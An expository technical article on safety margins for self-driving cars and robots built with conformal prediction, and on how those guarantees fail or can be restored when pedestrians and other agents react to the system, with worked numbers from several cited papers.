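# Safety guarantees that rest on predicting what other adaptive AI systems will do

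## What does it mean to base a safety guarantee on a prediction about another agent?

Many autonomous systems stay safe by predicting what the people and machines around them will do, and by keeping extra distance in case the prediction is wrong. Engineers often estimate how likely that distance is to be enough, for example a 90% probability that the robot will not hit anyone. They base the estimate on records of how the others behaved in the past. Most of the research concerns mobile robots and self-driving cars among pedestrians, but the others can also be AI systems, such as another company's driving software. Both people and AI systems can react to the system that predicts them, learn from it or work against it, and the old records may then no longer describe their behavior.

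The standard example is a car approaching a pedestrian. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses it throughout. The car is the ego agent, the system whose safety is at stake. The pedestrian is one of the other agents, whose behaviour the car predicts but does not control.

Suppose a self-driving car's software predicts that a pedestrian will keep walking straight along the pavement. People wander, so the software adds a radius r around each predicted position, which turns the predicted path into a tube. If the designers require the car to stay at least one metre from the pedestrian, it plans a route that stays 1 + r metres from the predicted position at every moment. As long as the pedestrian stays inside the tube, they are at most r from the predicted position, so the car is still at least a metre away.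 The radius r is the safety margin and the tube is the prediction set. Coverage is how often the true path falls inside the tube, and a path that leaves it is a miss. If the car can always find such a route, it is safe at least as often as the tube covers the path, so the guarantee depends on how the designers choose r.

### Split conformal prediction

The usual tool for picking r is split conformal prediction, a statistical recipe from 2002 that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out in textbook form. For the car it goes like this:

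1. Divide the recorded encounters into two piles, and train the predictor on one of them.
2. Run the finished predictor on the other pile, the calibration data, which holds N encounters. For each encounter, note how far the real path strayed from the predicted one at the worst moment. This number is the nonconformity score.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
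4. Use that score as r.

With 99 calibration encounters and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the radius is the 90th smallest error, and nine recorded errors were larger. With only eight encounters, the formula gives rank 9, but there are only eight errors, so the radius is infinite. Without the "+ 1", 100 encounters would give the 90th smallest error, which covers a new case with probability 90/101, slightly under 90%. With the "+ 1", the formula gives the 91st.

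The proof is short. Put the new encounter's score in with the 99 old ones, and suppose there are no ties. The pedestrian stays inside the tube exactly when the new score is among the 90 smallest of the 100. Now comes the assumption of exchangeability: one could shuffle the 100 encounters without changing their joint probability, so the new encounter has no special place among them. Its rank is then equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, and the chance that it is 90 or lower is exactly 90%. (Ties can only push the figure up.)

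The argument doesn't depend on any property of the predictor. A bad predictor produces large scores and therefore a wide tube, but the tube still covers at the stated rate. The encounters must be exchangeable, but they don't have to be independent. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck, for example, are exchangeable even though each card changes the odds for the next.

Without exchangeability, we can't infer from the 100 scores that a new score is equally likely to fall at any rank. Suppose the calibration errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, so r is about 0.9 metres. Then the car starts driving more briskly, pedestrians become harder to predict, and the new errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1.5 metres. The probability that an error stays within r is now 0.9/1.5, or 60%.

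### From a radius to a plan

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, put such radii into a model predictive controller, a planner that works out a route, carries out only the first move and then plans again. They describe safety by a function c(x, Y) of the ego agent's state x and the other agents' positions Y, for instance the distance between them minus the required distance. The car is safe when c is zero or more. Since the planner knows only the predicted positions Ŷ, it demands

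c(x, Ŷ) ≥ L · C,

where C is the conformal radius and L is the most that c can change per metre of movement by the others. For a distance, L is 1. If the pedestrian is really somewhere else, at most C away, then c drops by at most L · C and is still not negative.

The car has to be safe at every time step of a drive. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the total failure probability δ by the number of steps T, so that the chances of a miss at each step add up to no more than δ. This makes the tubes wide. With δ = 0.05, 20 steps and 2,000 calibration trajectories, the rank formula picks the 1,996th score, which is the fifth-largest error. In a test with pedestrians from the crowd simulator ORCA, 498 of 500 trajectories (99.6%) stayed inside their tubes, above the 95% the theorem required.

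They also simulated a car driving through an intersection with four pedestrians, using the driving simulator CARLA. The car violated the distance requirement in 1 of 100 runs. That is a good result, but the experiment departs from the theorem in places. The drive lasted 60 planning steps, but the researchers split δ over only 30 because calibration data was scarce, so by their own arithmetic the bound for the full drive is 10% rather than 5%. They also softened the constraint so that the planner would always find a route, whereas the theorem assumes that one exists at every step.

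A more consequential assumption is that the car's behavior does not change the distribution of the pedestrians' paths. Lindemann and colleagues defend this as roughly true of a car that drives conservatively, but concede that it leaves out what happens when, for example, a robot comes too close to someone. Their tests cannot show whether the assumption holds, because the controller ran against trajectories the researchers had collected in advance, and the simulated pedestrians apparently had no way to respond to it.

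### Four promises behind one percentage

"Ninety per cent coverage" can mean several things. The proof above establishes what statisticians call marginal coverage, in which the 90% is an average over the random draw of both the 99 recorded encounters and the new one. If a thousand car makers each recorded their own 99 encounters, set their own radius and then met one pedestrian, about 900 of those pedestrians would stay inside their tubes.

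A real maker will use one calibration set for millions of encounters, so it cares about coverage given that set. This coverage is a fixed number and may be below 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how it varies from maker to maker if the encounters are independent draws from a single distribution (exchangeability is not enough here). With 99 calibration cases, α = 0.1 and no ties, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Roughly 6% of makers would have coverage below 85% even if they made no mistakes.

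A maker who dislikes those odds can aim for a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, a future score stays under the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses this kind of guarantee for teams of robots. This requires a wider tube. To be 95% sure of 90% coverage from 99 cases, the maker has to use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th.

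Long-run coverage means that the share of misses approaches α over many rounds. Some online methods, including adaptive conformal inference, achieve this for any sequence of events, without assuming exchangeability. But long-run coverage doesn't guarantee anything about a single round. A forecaster who announces an infinitely wide tube in nine rounds out of ten and an empty one in the tenth has exactly 90% long-run coverage, but gives a pedestrian in the tenth round no protection.

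A passenger presumably wants 90% coverage for this pedestrian, at this speed, in this light. An overall figure of 90% doesn't guarantee that. If four fifths of pedestrians are adults, whom the tube covers 97.5% of the time, and one fifth are children, whom it covers 60% of the time, overall coverage is still 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when continuous quantities such as speed describe the situation, any method that guarantees coverage in each situation for every possible distribution must return prediction sets of infinite expected size, which makes it useless. The calibration data never contain the exact situation at hand, so they cannot rule out unusual behavior there. Using a separate radius for children and for adults can guarantee coverage for each group, provided that each has enough calibration cases of its own. The bare minimum is nine per group at α = 0.1.

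Bayesian prediction is another way to estimate a probability about this pedestrian. The predictor starts with a set of hypotheses (the pedestrian is heading for the bus stop, is about to cross, or is absorbed in a phone), gives each a prior probability, and updates the probabilities as the pedestrian moves. The safety margin is the radius that contains 90% of the predicted probability. Unlike a single conformal radius, this margin takes the car's latest observations into account. However, the 90% is calculated from the model, so pedestrians will actually stay within the radius about 90% of the time only if the model and the prior are about right. Lindemann and colleagues knew of no earlier planner of this type that had a valid safety guarantee without strong assumptions about the predictor or the agents.

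### Four ways in which behaviour can change

Except for long-run coverage, all of these figures depend on the other agents behaving as they did before. The agents may change their behavior for quite different reasons.

Drift has causes that would exist even without the ego vehicle. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) mentions traffic density, road visibility and social norms. In its simulations, a vehicle drove down a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. The researchers built ten altered environments, which all raised the other agents' range of speeds by the same small amount and each shifted their destinations a little further than the one before. A planner that committed to its whole route at the start and had calibration data only from the original conditions often broke the safety constraint. Planners that widened the radius, based on an estimate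 of how far the new conditions were from the calibration data, kept their 90% coverage and were almost perfectly safe. Drift is the easiest case in one respect, because the ego agent can observe it (in these tests, through how fast the others moved sideways) without its own plan being the cause.

In reaction by a fixed rule, the ego agent is the cause. A reaction rule is whatever turns what another agent sees into what it does. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write it as an equation for the pedestrian's next position,

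y(t+1) = f(y(t), x(t), u(t), ν(t)),

where y is the pedestrian's state, x the car's state, u the car's steering and acceleration, and ν a random term for the pedestrian's intentions. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car may wait when the car accelerates. The function f is the same in both cases, and only its inputs differ. When a change in the ego agent's own policy changes the others' behaviour in this way, the result is a policy-induced shift.

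A policy-induced shift is a problem because it is circular. The radius affects the car's plan, the plan affects what the pedestrian does, and the pedestrian's behavior determines how large the radius should have been. This happens even among cooperating robots. Cherenson and Panagou point out that changing the margin alters the robots' paths, and potentially the distribution of the data used to calculate the margin, so engineers cannot in general set it offline.

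Learning changes the rule by which an agent responds. Suppose people in a town learn over several months that a certain make of car always brakes for them, and they begin to step out in front of it. The same car at the same speed now gets a different response in June than it got in January, so an equation without memory can no longer describe the pedestrians. If the maker reinstalled the old driving software, pedestrians with a fixed rule would go back to their old behaviour, but pedestrians who had learned probably would not, or not soon. The January records may then not fit any policy the maker could choose.

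It is worse still if the other agent deliberately plays against the ego agent, choosing its behaviour for the effect it will have and perhaps knowing how the ego agent sets its margin. A driver who has worked out that the car always keeps 1 + r metres can cut in and count on it to yield. A saboteur can search for the movement that the predictor handles worst. Under drift, nobody chooses when the predictor misses, so a 10% miss rate gives some idea of the harm to expect. The same rate is a poor guide when an opponent can time the misses to do the most damage.

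Real agents may combine these. Another company's driving software could react by a fixed rule for months, then switch to a new one as soon as it is updated.

### Silent failure

A silent failure is a loss of coverage that the system's reported figures do not show. For example, the car whose prediction errors grew by half still reports 90% coverage when the true figure is 60%. The designers set the 90% when they chose α, and the radius came from the old scores, so neither number reflects new encounters with the current pedestrians.

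Collision counts do not reliably reveal the problem. In the corridor tests of Rahaman and colleagues, planners that replanned at every step had fewer collisions even where coverage had deteriorated, because they could correct their course after a miss. An engineer who watched only collisions might conclude that the margin still held. Wide tubes can also hide a change. A planner that covers 99.6% of paths under a 95% guarantee can lose four percentage points of coverage before the guarantee fails, and by then the other agents may be behaving quite differently.

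A shortfall from a stated safety level can go unnoticed unless someone measures it. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a robot that fell slightly short of its stated 99% safety level. The researchers attribute this to the neural network that estimated the margin during operation. They also expect the method to suffer if behaviour shifts after deployment, since several of its parts rely on an offline data set. They detected the shortfall by comparing the stated level with their test results, but a deployed robot that never made this comparison would keep reporting 99%.

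## Does recalibrating on the new behaviour restore the guarantee?

When pedestrians no longer behave as they did in the calibration data, recording how they behave now and computing a new margin is sound if the cause is drift, because the car's margin doesn't affect the weather or social norms. Under a policy-induced shift, however, the new margin changes how pedestrians behave, so it may fit only how they behaved before it was introduced.

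Repeated recalibration can still restore the guarantee if the other AI systems react by a fixed rule and don't react too strongly. But the guarantee then applies to the point where the process settles, and it may take many rounds to settle or never do so.

### The loop in numbers

Suppose that when the car keeps a margin of r metres, 90% of prediction errors are below

e(r) = 1.2 − 0.5r.

The errors shrink as r grows because a car that stays further away gives pedestrians less reason to swerve. The engineers first record encounters without any margin, find that 90% of errors are below 1.2 metres, and install r = 1.2. With that margin, 90% of errors are below 0.6 metres, so the margin is twice as wide as those errors require. When the engineers recalibrate to 0.6, the car drives closer, the 90% threshold rises to 0.9, and coverage falls below the stated 90%. The next margins are 0.9, 0.75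 and 0.825, and they converge on 0.8, where e(0.8) = 0.8 and 90% of errors are below the margin in use.

The distance from 0.8 halves in every round because the slope of e has absolute value 0.5. A map that shrinks the distance between any two points by at least some fixed factor is called a contraction. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that applying the map repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. Most of the positive results below use this argument.

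With a slope of −1.5, each round would multiply the distance by 1.5, and the margins would swing more and more widely. Engineers can damp these swings by moving only halfway to the new margin, which in this case cuts the distance to a quarter per round. Damping fails if the feedback has the opposite sign. For example, a very cautious car might confuse people, so that e(r) = 0.1 + 1.5r. Every margin is then too small for the behaviour it causes, and half-steps only slow the growth.

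### Performative prediction

The general theory of such loops is called performative prediction. Juan Perdomo and colleagues founded the field in 2020. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) survey it in *Performative Prediction*, beginning with results by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon from the 1950s. The theory centres on a map D. For each predictor θ that someone might deploy, D(θ) is the probability distribution of the behaviour that follows. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

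A predictor is at performative equilibrium if no other predictor would fit D(θ) better. Retraining on the latest data then returns the same predictor. Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, is how far behaviour moves per unit of change in the predictor. The distance between two distributions here is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which one has to shift probability to turn one into the other.
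- β is how strongly a change in the data changes the slope of the loss function, and so how hard new data pull on the predictor.
- μ is the curvature of the loss function, which limits how far the best predictor moves under a given pull.

Two predictors that are d apart cause behaviours at most εd apart. The slopes of the loss then differ by at most βεd, and the two retrained predictors differ by at most βεd/μ. If εβ/μ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, so repeated retraining converges to a unique equilibrium. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) recovers this theorem as a special case of its own.

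An equilibrium needn't be a good place to end up. A car whose software predicts that pedestrians will wait drives briskly, and pedestrians may wait because it drives briskly. If the software predicts that they will step out, the car crawls, and they may step out because it crawls. Both predictions are accurate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always predict accurately, however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. (When the contraction condition holds, there can't be two such equilibria at once, but the only one may still be the unpleasant one.)

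### Recalibrating a vehicle's margin in rounds

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, apply this idea to the safety margin itself. They split each round into two steps. The conformal step turns a distribution of encounters into a margin, and the planning step turns that margin into a new distribution of encounters. Let L_CP be the most that the margin can change per unit of change in behaviour, and L_MPC the most that behaviour can change per unit of change in the margin. If

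L_CP · L_MPC < 1,

a full round is a contraction. The distributions converge to a single D*, and a margin calibrated on D* is valid for the behaviour it causes.

Either constant can be large. Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but a percentile can jump. Suppose 90.5% of prediction errors are 0.2 metres and the other 9.5%, from people who turn round, are 2 metres. The 90% margin is 0.2 metres. If one more pedestrian in a hundred turns round, the average error grows by only 1.8 centimetres, but the margin grows by 1.8 metres, a hundred times as much. A planner's chosen path can also change abruptly, for instance when a slightly wider margin makes the car pass on the left instead of the right. Binny and Dixit exclude such abrupt switching when they justify L_MPC, and they don't estimate either constant for their simulated vehicles.

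The updates are also smoothed, so the next margin is (1 − γ) times the old one plus γ times the newly computed one. In the main experiments γ was 0.8 or 0.9, so each update moved the margin 80% or 90% of the way to the newly computed value.

The vehicles started on a circle and headed for goals roughly opposite, so their paths tended to cross. Each vehicle predicted the others' movements with a neural network and replanned as it went. In the two-vehicle tests, only the ego vehicle had a margin, and the tolerated miss rate was 15%. In the three-vehicle tests, every vehicle had a margin, and the tolerated rate was 10%. One-time calibration used 1,000 encounters, and iterative calibration split the same number into four rounds of 250. Another version also retrained the predictor in every round without using more data. The table gives the results of 200 test runs per setting. A run succeeded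 if the ego vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no collision occurred.

| Method | Misses, two vehicles | Collisions | Success | Misses, three vehicles | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 43.00% | 57.00% | – | 35.17% | 24.50% |
| One-time calibration | 0.30% | 0.00% | 90.50% | 40.40% | 2.33% | 88.50% |
| Iterative calibration | 12.35% | 0.50% | 96.50% | 11.03% | 1.00% | 87.50% |
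| Iterative, with retraining | 4.10% | 1.50% | 97.00% | 7.10% | 0.00% | 97.00% |

One-time calibration made the margin far too wide with two vehicles and too narrow with three, and an engineer would have had trouble predicting the direction of either error. With two vehicles, the margin missed 0.30% of the time when 15% was acceptable. The ego vehicle strayed about twice as far from its intended path as it did under iterative calibration, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, the margin missed 40.40% of the time when 10% was acceptable, probably because the calibration data came from vehicles without margins and all three had since acquired one.

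The three-vehicle case is also a clear example of a silent failure. Collisions had fallen from 35.17% to 2.33%, which looks like a success, but coverage was about 60%, not the stated 90%.

Iterative calibration fixed the two-vehicle case. With three vehicles its miss rate was 11.03%, slightly above the limit, which could be chance with this many test runs. The procedure stops once the margin changes by less than a set amount, which happened after about four rounds. When Binny and Dixit continued past that point, the margins began to oscillate and drift apart again, especially with little smoothing, which is harder to attribute to chance. They conclude that the fixed point is unstable. If so, the contraction condition did not hold, and the procedure had stopped when the margins happened to be changing slowly.

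A small last step is weak evidence of convergence. If each round multiplies distances by a factor k < 1, the remaining distance to the fixed point is at most k/(1 − k) times the last step. This bound equals the last step when k = 0.5 but is nineteen times as large when k = 0.95, and the engineers don't know k.

Retraining the predictor as well gave the best three-vehicle results, and the margins stabilised. This is presumably because a retrained predictor can learn the new behaviour, whereas with a fixed predictor the margin alone has to account for it.

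### How much reaction is too much?

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask what any method could achieve, given how strongly the others react. They measure the reaction in total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The environment has sensitivity L if, for any two predictors f and g,

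TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L · d(f, g),

where d is a distance between predictors. Their transfer theorem concerns a predictor f̂ that is within ε of the equilibrium predictor f*. (This ε is a distance, not the sensitivity from earlier.) Suppose the engineers fix f̂, then record fresh encounters and calibrate on them. Coverage at equilibrium is then at least 1 − α − Lε. With α = 0.1, L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, it is at least 88%.

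The proof has two steps. First, calibration data and new encounters both come from D(f̂), so the ordinary conformal argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α under D(f̂). Second, switching from D(f̂) to D(f*) changes the probability of any event, including the outcome falling inside the prediction set, by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is at most Lε. The calibration data have to be fresh because a predictor usually makes smaller errors on its own training data, and calibrating on those errors would make the margin too narrow.

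The first step doesn't depend on L. If engineers freeze the predictor and calibrate on the behaviour it causes, the 90% guarantee holds for that predictor, however strongly other systems react to it. Equilibrium matters only because the engineers will keep retraining the predictor.

However, this depends on Mahrous and Di Pietro's assumption that behaviour depends on the predictor but not on the width of the prediction set, which suits lending better than driving. Loan applicants may well react to a bank's decision without seeing an error bar, but pedestrians react to how far away the car stays, so a newly calibrated margin can change their behaviour and make even fresh data out of date. The transfer theorem as it stands therefore doesn't cover Binny and Dixit's vehicles.

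Engineers can freeze the margin too and count misses. If the true miss rate were 10% or more, the chance of 29 independent encounters without a miss would be at most 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. This tests a given margin without assuming equilibrium, as long as the reaction rule stays fixed. It doesn't help engineers find a margin that passes, and they have to try the margin on real people.

### Impossibility at L = 1 and above

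Mahrous and Di Pietro also prove that if L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage at equilibrium and useful prediction sets in every such environment. The proof uses an abstract yes-or-no outcome, which here can be whether a pedestrian crosses or waits.

The car's software predicts that a pedestrian will cross with probability θ. In one town, people react to the prediction so that the true probability is slightly higher, θ + ε, up to a ceiling of 1 − ε. In another town it is slightly lower, θ − ε, down to a floor of ε. Between these limits, the true probability changes one for one with the prediction, so L = 1 in both towns. Each time the software is retrained, θ is set to the observed crossing frequency. Repeated retraining therefore raises θ in the first town until almost everybody crosses, and lowers it in the second until almost everybody waits.

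If the tolerated miss rate is 10% and ε is small, the only useful prediction set at equilibrium is "crosses" in the town where θ rises and "waits" in the town where it falls. The set "crosses or waits" is always correct but excludes nothing. The software therefore has to work out which town it is in, while the two differ by at most 2ε at any given θ. However large n is, n observations are not enough to tell the towns apart reliably if ε is of the order of 1/n, whichever predictions the software tries.

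The paper's abstract states the impossibility for L > 1, but the theorem also includes L = 1, and the proof supports including it. The two towns have a sensitivity of exactly 1. They also qualify as environments for any higher L, because L is only an upper limit on the reaction.

This result supports only limited conclusions about a real street. It covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that recalibration must fail in any particular environment with L above 1. The equilibrium in the proof also takes many rounds to reach. Starting from θ = 0.5, even retraining on unlimited data moves θ by only ε per round, so with ε = 1/n it takes roughly n/2 rounds to get there. The car might not reach that equilibrium, where coverage can't be guaranteed, within its service life.

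The most awkward limitation is that L depends on the unit used to measure distance between predictors. If the software expressed θ in percentage points instead of as a fraction, L would fall from 1 to 0.01 even though nothing on the street had changed. An engineer who has measured L therefore can't simply compare it with 1. It is safer to divide how far the retrained predictor moves by how far the deployed one moved, because the units cancel.

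Mahrous and Di Pietro argue that the impossibility is compatible with Perdomo's proof that accurate prediction is always possible, because Perdomo's result concerns predicted probabilities and theirs concerns sets that have to exclude something. For example, at θ = 0.5 the forecast is off by only ε in both towns, so it is almost perfectly accurate, but it doesn't help decide whether to rule out "crosses" or "waits".

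### The price in data

When L is below 1, guarantees are possible but need more data. Suppose the true probability of crossing is a + Lθ when the prediction is θ, so at equilibrium it is a/(1 − L). An error of δ in estimating a changes the prediction by δ, which changes behaviour by Lδ, which changes the next prediction, and so on. The total error is δ(1 + L + L² + …) = δ/(1 − L). At L = 0.9, an error of one percentage point in a becomes an error of ten percentage points in the equilibrium prediction.

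Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting the amplification takes about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5, 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method that returns informative sets can improve on this growth rate in the worst case. Their algorithm matches it, up to logarithmic factors, when the loss function is smooth and well curved. It retrains for a while, averages the later predictors and then calibrates on fresh data. A version with weaker assumptions about the loss needs about 1/(1 − L)³ times as much data, or 1,000 times at L = 0.9.

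In their simulations, the number of samples needed to bring the miss rate within two percentage points of the target was roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97, for values of L up to 0.7. This formula gives 204 samples without feedback and 525 at L = 0.5. The increase is 2.6 times, rather than the 4 times that 1/(1 − L)² alone would give, because the constant 97 still matters at these sample sizes. When they simulated the two towns, the method failed in every run with 5,000 or more observations, nearly always by returning "crosses or waits". A car with that output would presumably stop for everyone, so its engineers would notice the failure.

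A more realistic test used records of real credit applicants and simulated how applicants would adapt to the scoring model. As the adaptation grew stronger, prediction intervals calibrated on the original records stayed about as wide, but their coverage fell well below the nominal 90%. The proposed algorithm kept coverage close to 90%, but its intervals were noticeably wider once the adaptation was strong.

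The paper recommends estimating L from pilot deployments before relying on the guarantee. But L has to bound the reaction to a switch between any two predictors, and a pilot compares only a few. The largest reaction seen in a pilot therefore gives only a lower bound on L, while the guarantee needs an upper bound.

### Coverage on the way to equilibrium

A guarantee that holds at equilibrium does not protect the people the car meets before then. In Binny and Dixit's two-vehicle test of iterative calibration, the miss rate rose from 0.20% after the first round to 16.60% after the second, above the tolerated 15%, and the collision rate rose from zero to 6.5%. By the fourth round, the collision rate had fallen to 0.5%. With three vehicles and a retrained predictor, the miss rates in successive rounds were 71.25%, 26.80%, 12.25% and 7.10%, so only the last met the 10% limit. These rounds took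 only computing time in a simulator, but on a road each would consist of hundreds of encounters with people.

The number of rounds needed depends on the contraction factor. If each round halves the distance to equilibrium, four rounds reduce it more than tenfold. If each round removes only a tenth of the remaining distance, a tenfold reduction takes 22 rounds.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, avoid the dangerous early rounds by starting from a setting that is certainly safe and loosening it step by step. Adapted to the car, the method works like this. The engineers begin with a very wide margin, say 3 metres, and record encounters. For each narrower margin they then add up three terms:

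1. the miss rate that this margin would have had on the recorded encounters
2. an allowance for sampling error
3. a guard against the reaction, equal to a constant τ times the reduction in the margin.

They move to the narrowest margin that keeps the total within the tolerated rate. Suppose a 2-metre margin would have missed 2% of the recorded encounters, the sampling allowance is 3 percentage points and τ is 5 points per metre. The total is exactly 10%, so they can go down to 2 metres this round if they tolerate 10%. They then record encounters at 2 metres and repeat the calculation, stopping when the next permitted step is too small to be worthwhile.

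The guard works because the true miss rate at the new margin is at most the rate under the old behaviour plus any increase from the reaction. Let γ (no longer the smoothing weight) be the most that the reaction can add per metre. If τ is at least γ, then with a chosen probability the risk stays within the limit in every round, including the last. The final setting is also not much more cautious than necessary. Unlike calibration at equilibrium, this protects the people the car meets before the final round.

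Mahrous and Di Pietro correctly object that controlling a risk number does not in general give coverage of a prediction set. But Li and colleagues explicitly allow prediction sets whose loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and the expected loss is then the miss rate. A smaller gap remains because their theorem assumes a loss that varies continuously with the threshold, which a hit-or-miss loss need not do. They state that the theory extends to losses with jumps, and in their experiment they replace a sharp cut-off with a very steep ramp.

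That experiment concerned automatic credit approval, again with real records and simulated reactions. Applicants could lower their predicted risk of default by 0.3 if that would get them approved. The tolerated error was 30%, each round used 2,000 samples, and γ was at most 1.38 in tests. With the guard τ at or above that level, the guarantee held. The final risk also stayed within the limit for some smaller values of τ, such as 0.5 and 1.0, which suggests that the guard is conservative. A second experiment used the average of the worst 10% of losses, a measure more relevant to safety. It needed 10,000 samples per round, and τ had to be ten times γ.

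This method would be hard to apply to traffic. It requires a starting point with no loss, and a car on a motorway may not have one, since standing still there is dangerous. It also requires a trustworthy upper limit on γ, which Li and colleagues suggest basing on domain knowledge. Strict limits require a lot of data. If there may be 100 rounds and the overall failure probability is 10%, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives an allowance of about 4.4 percentage points with 2,000 samples per round. Reducing the allowance to one point takes about 38,000 samples per round. Li and colleagues use sharper bounds in practice, which lower these numbers.

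### When the others keep changing

All these methods assume that D exists, that is, that the same predictor or margin always leads to the same distribution of behaviour. Pedestrians who learn can violate this assumption, because their response to today's car also depends on their experience with last year's. If they adapt within days and the engineers recalibrate once a year, D can describe the behaviour people settle into with little error. But if the engineers recalibrate monthly and people take years to adapt, every calibration set records behaviour that is still changing.

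Lee and Zrnic study a related case, in which part of the behaviour reacts to the predictor and the rest drifts for outside reasons. The equilibrium then moves, and retraining has to chase it. From their one-round inequality it follows that if the equilibrium moves by a distance v each round and retraining shrinks distances by a factor k, the predictor ends up at most v/(1 − k) behind. That is two moves behind at k = 0.5 and ten at k = 0.9. They bound the accumulated excess loss by the total distance the equilibrium travels, so retraining works well under slow drift, and may work badly when conditions jump about. (The bound is on prediction loss. They don't treat coverage.)

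Outside drift can also help. If half of the behaviour has nothing to do with the predictor, the feedback is only half as strong. A loop that would have multiplied errors by 1.5 each round now multiplies them by 0.75, so retraining can follow the moving equilibrium instead of diverging.

Recalibration can fail even without drift if several systems learn at once. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) analyses a model in which several predictors forecast the same outcome and jointly push it away from their forecasts, much as a forecast of congestion sends drivers to other roads. Under mild conditions the model has exactly one equilibrium, which is also the best outcome for the predictors as a group. They reach it if they update cautiously enough for the influence they have. But for any fixed speed of updating, a large enough combined influence makes the process chaotic,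 meaning that two runs that start almost alike can keep separating and coming close again without end. The system may then never reach the equilibrium for which the guarantee holds. Because stability depends on combined influence, a car maker that recalibrates cautiously and would be stable alone could become part of an unstable system when enough other makers start recalibrating on the same pedestrians.

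## Can a guarantee be carried over to a new policy before it is tried?

When engineers recalibrate a margin, they learn how good it was only after people have encountered the car that used it, so a guarantee made in advance would be safer. Records of the old policy can support such a guarantee for a new one if the engineers also know something about what will change. If they know the most that other agents can react, they can add that distance to the margin. If they know exactly how the car's own choices will change, they can give more weight to past encounters that resemble future ones. Both approaches work only if the other agents keep reacting by the same rule, which an AI system may not do if its developer retrains it in the meantime.

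### Adding the largest possible reaction to the margin

Suppose the car has driven with a radius r for an episode of 1,000 encounters. The engineers calculate q, the radius that those encounters actually required, and find that it is smaller than r, so they want to use a smaller radius r′ in the next episode.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compare how the same pedestrian, with the same intentions and random impulses, moves under the car's old and new policies. If the change of policy can shift the pedestrian's position by at most M metres at any moment, the prediction error grows by at most M. Every pedestrian who stayed within q metres of the prediction under the old policy then stays within q + M under the new one. If q covered 90% of pedestrians before, q + M covers at least 90% now. The argument comes from adversarially robust conformal prediction, which Gendler and colleagues introduced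 in 2022 for data that someone may shift by a limited amount; here, the car's change of policy causes the shift.

The engineers can't calculate M directly, because it depends on the new policy, which depends on the new radius, which depends on M. Two constants get around this. Let β be the furthest that the pedestrian can move per unit of change in the car's controls, and L the most that the controls can change per metre of change in the radius. With κ = βL, the reaction is at most κ|r′ − r|, so the new radius is safe if

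r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

The smallest solution depends on whether the margin has to shrink or grow:

- If q ≤ r, then r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).
- If q > r, then r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ), provided that κ is below 1.

If r = 2, q = 0.8 and κ = 0.25, the radius can shrink to (0.8 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.04 metres. Pedestrians' reaction to this 0.96-metre change can add up to 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 metres, and 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04, so the bound holds with no slack. Ordinary recalibration would have set the radius to 0.8 metres, although pedestrians could then have strayed by up to 0.8 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 1.1 metres.

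When the margin shrinks, the rule moves it 1/(1 + κ) of the way towards q, which is 80% when κ = 0.25. Binny and Dixit's smoothing with γ = 0.8 would take the same step. When the margin is too narrow, smoothing stops short of q, but this rule goes beyond it in case the wider margin itself makes pedestrians less predictable. With r = 1, q = 1.3 and κ = 0.25, the new radius is 1.4 metres. With κ = 0.9, it would be 4 metres. If κ is 1 or more, no wider margin is certain to be enough, because every extra metre might add a metre or more of error.

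Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also accept a 5% chance of unlucky calibration data, so with 1,000 encounters they set q to the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st. With fewer than 150 encounters, their formula gives no usable rank. The 5% applies to each episode separately, so engineers who want the guarantees for all twenty episodes to hold have to choose a much smaller percentage for each.

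The procedure needs a safe starting point, as does the method of Li and colleagues. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest starting with a radius wide enough for any policy the car might use.

### Where the bound on the reaction comes from

The guarantee is only as reliable as κ. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive β from the equations of motion. A change in the controls moves the car a little further from its old path at every step, and the pedestrian responds to the car's new position. The pedestrian's next response then depends on where the previous response left them. Because the bound uses the worst case at every step, it grows exponentially with the length of the encounter.

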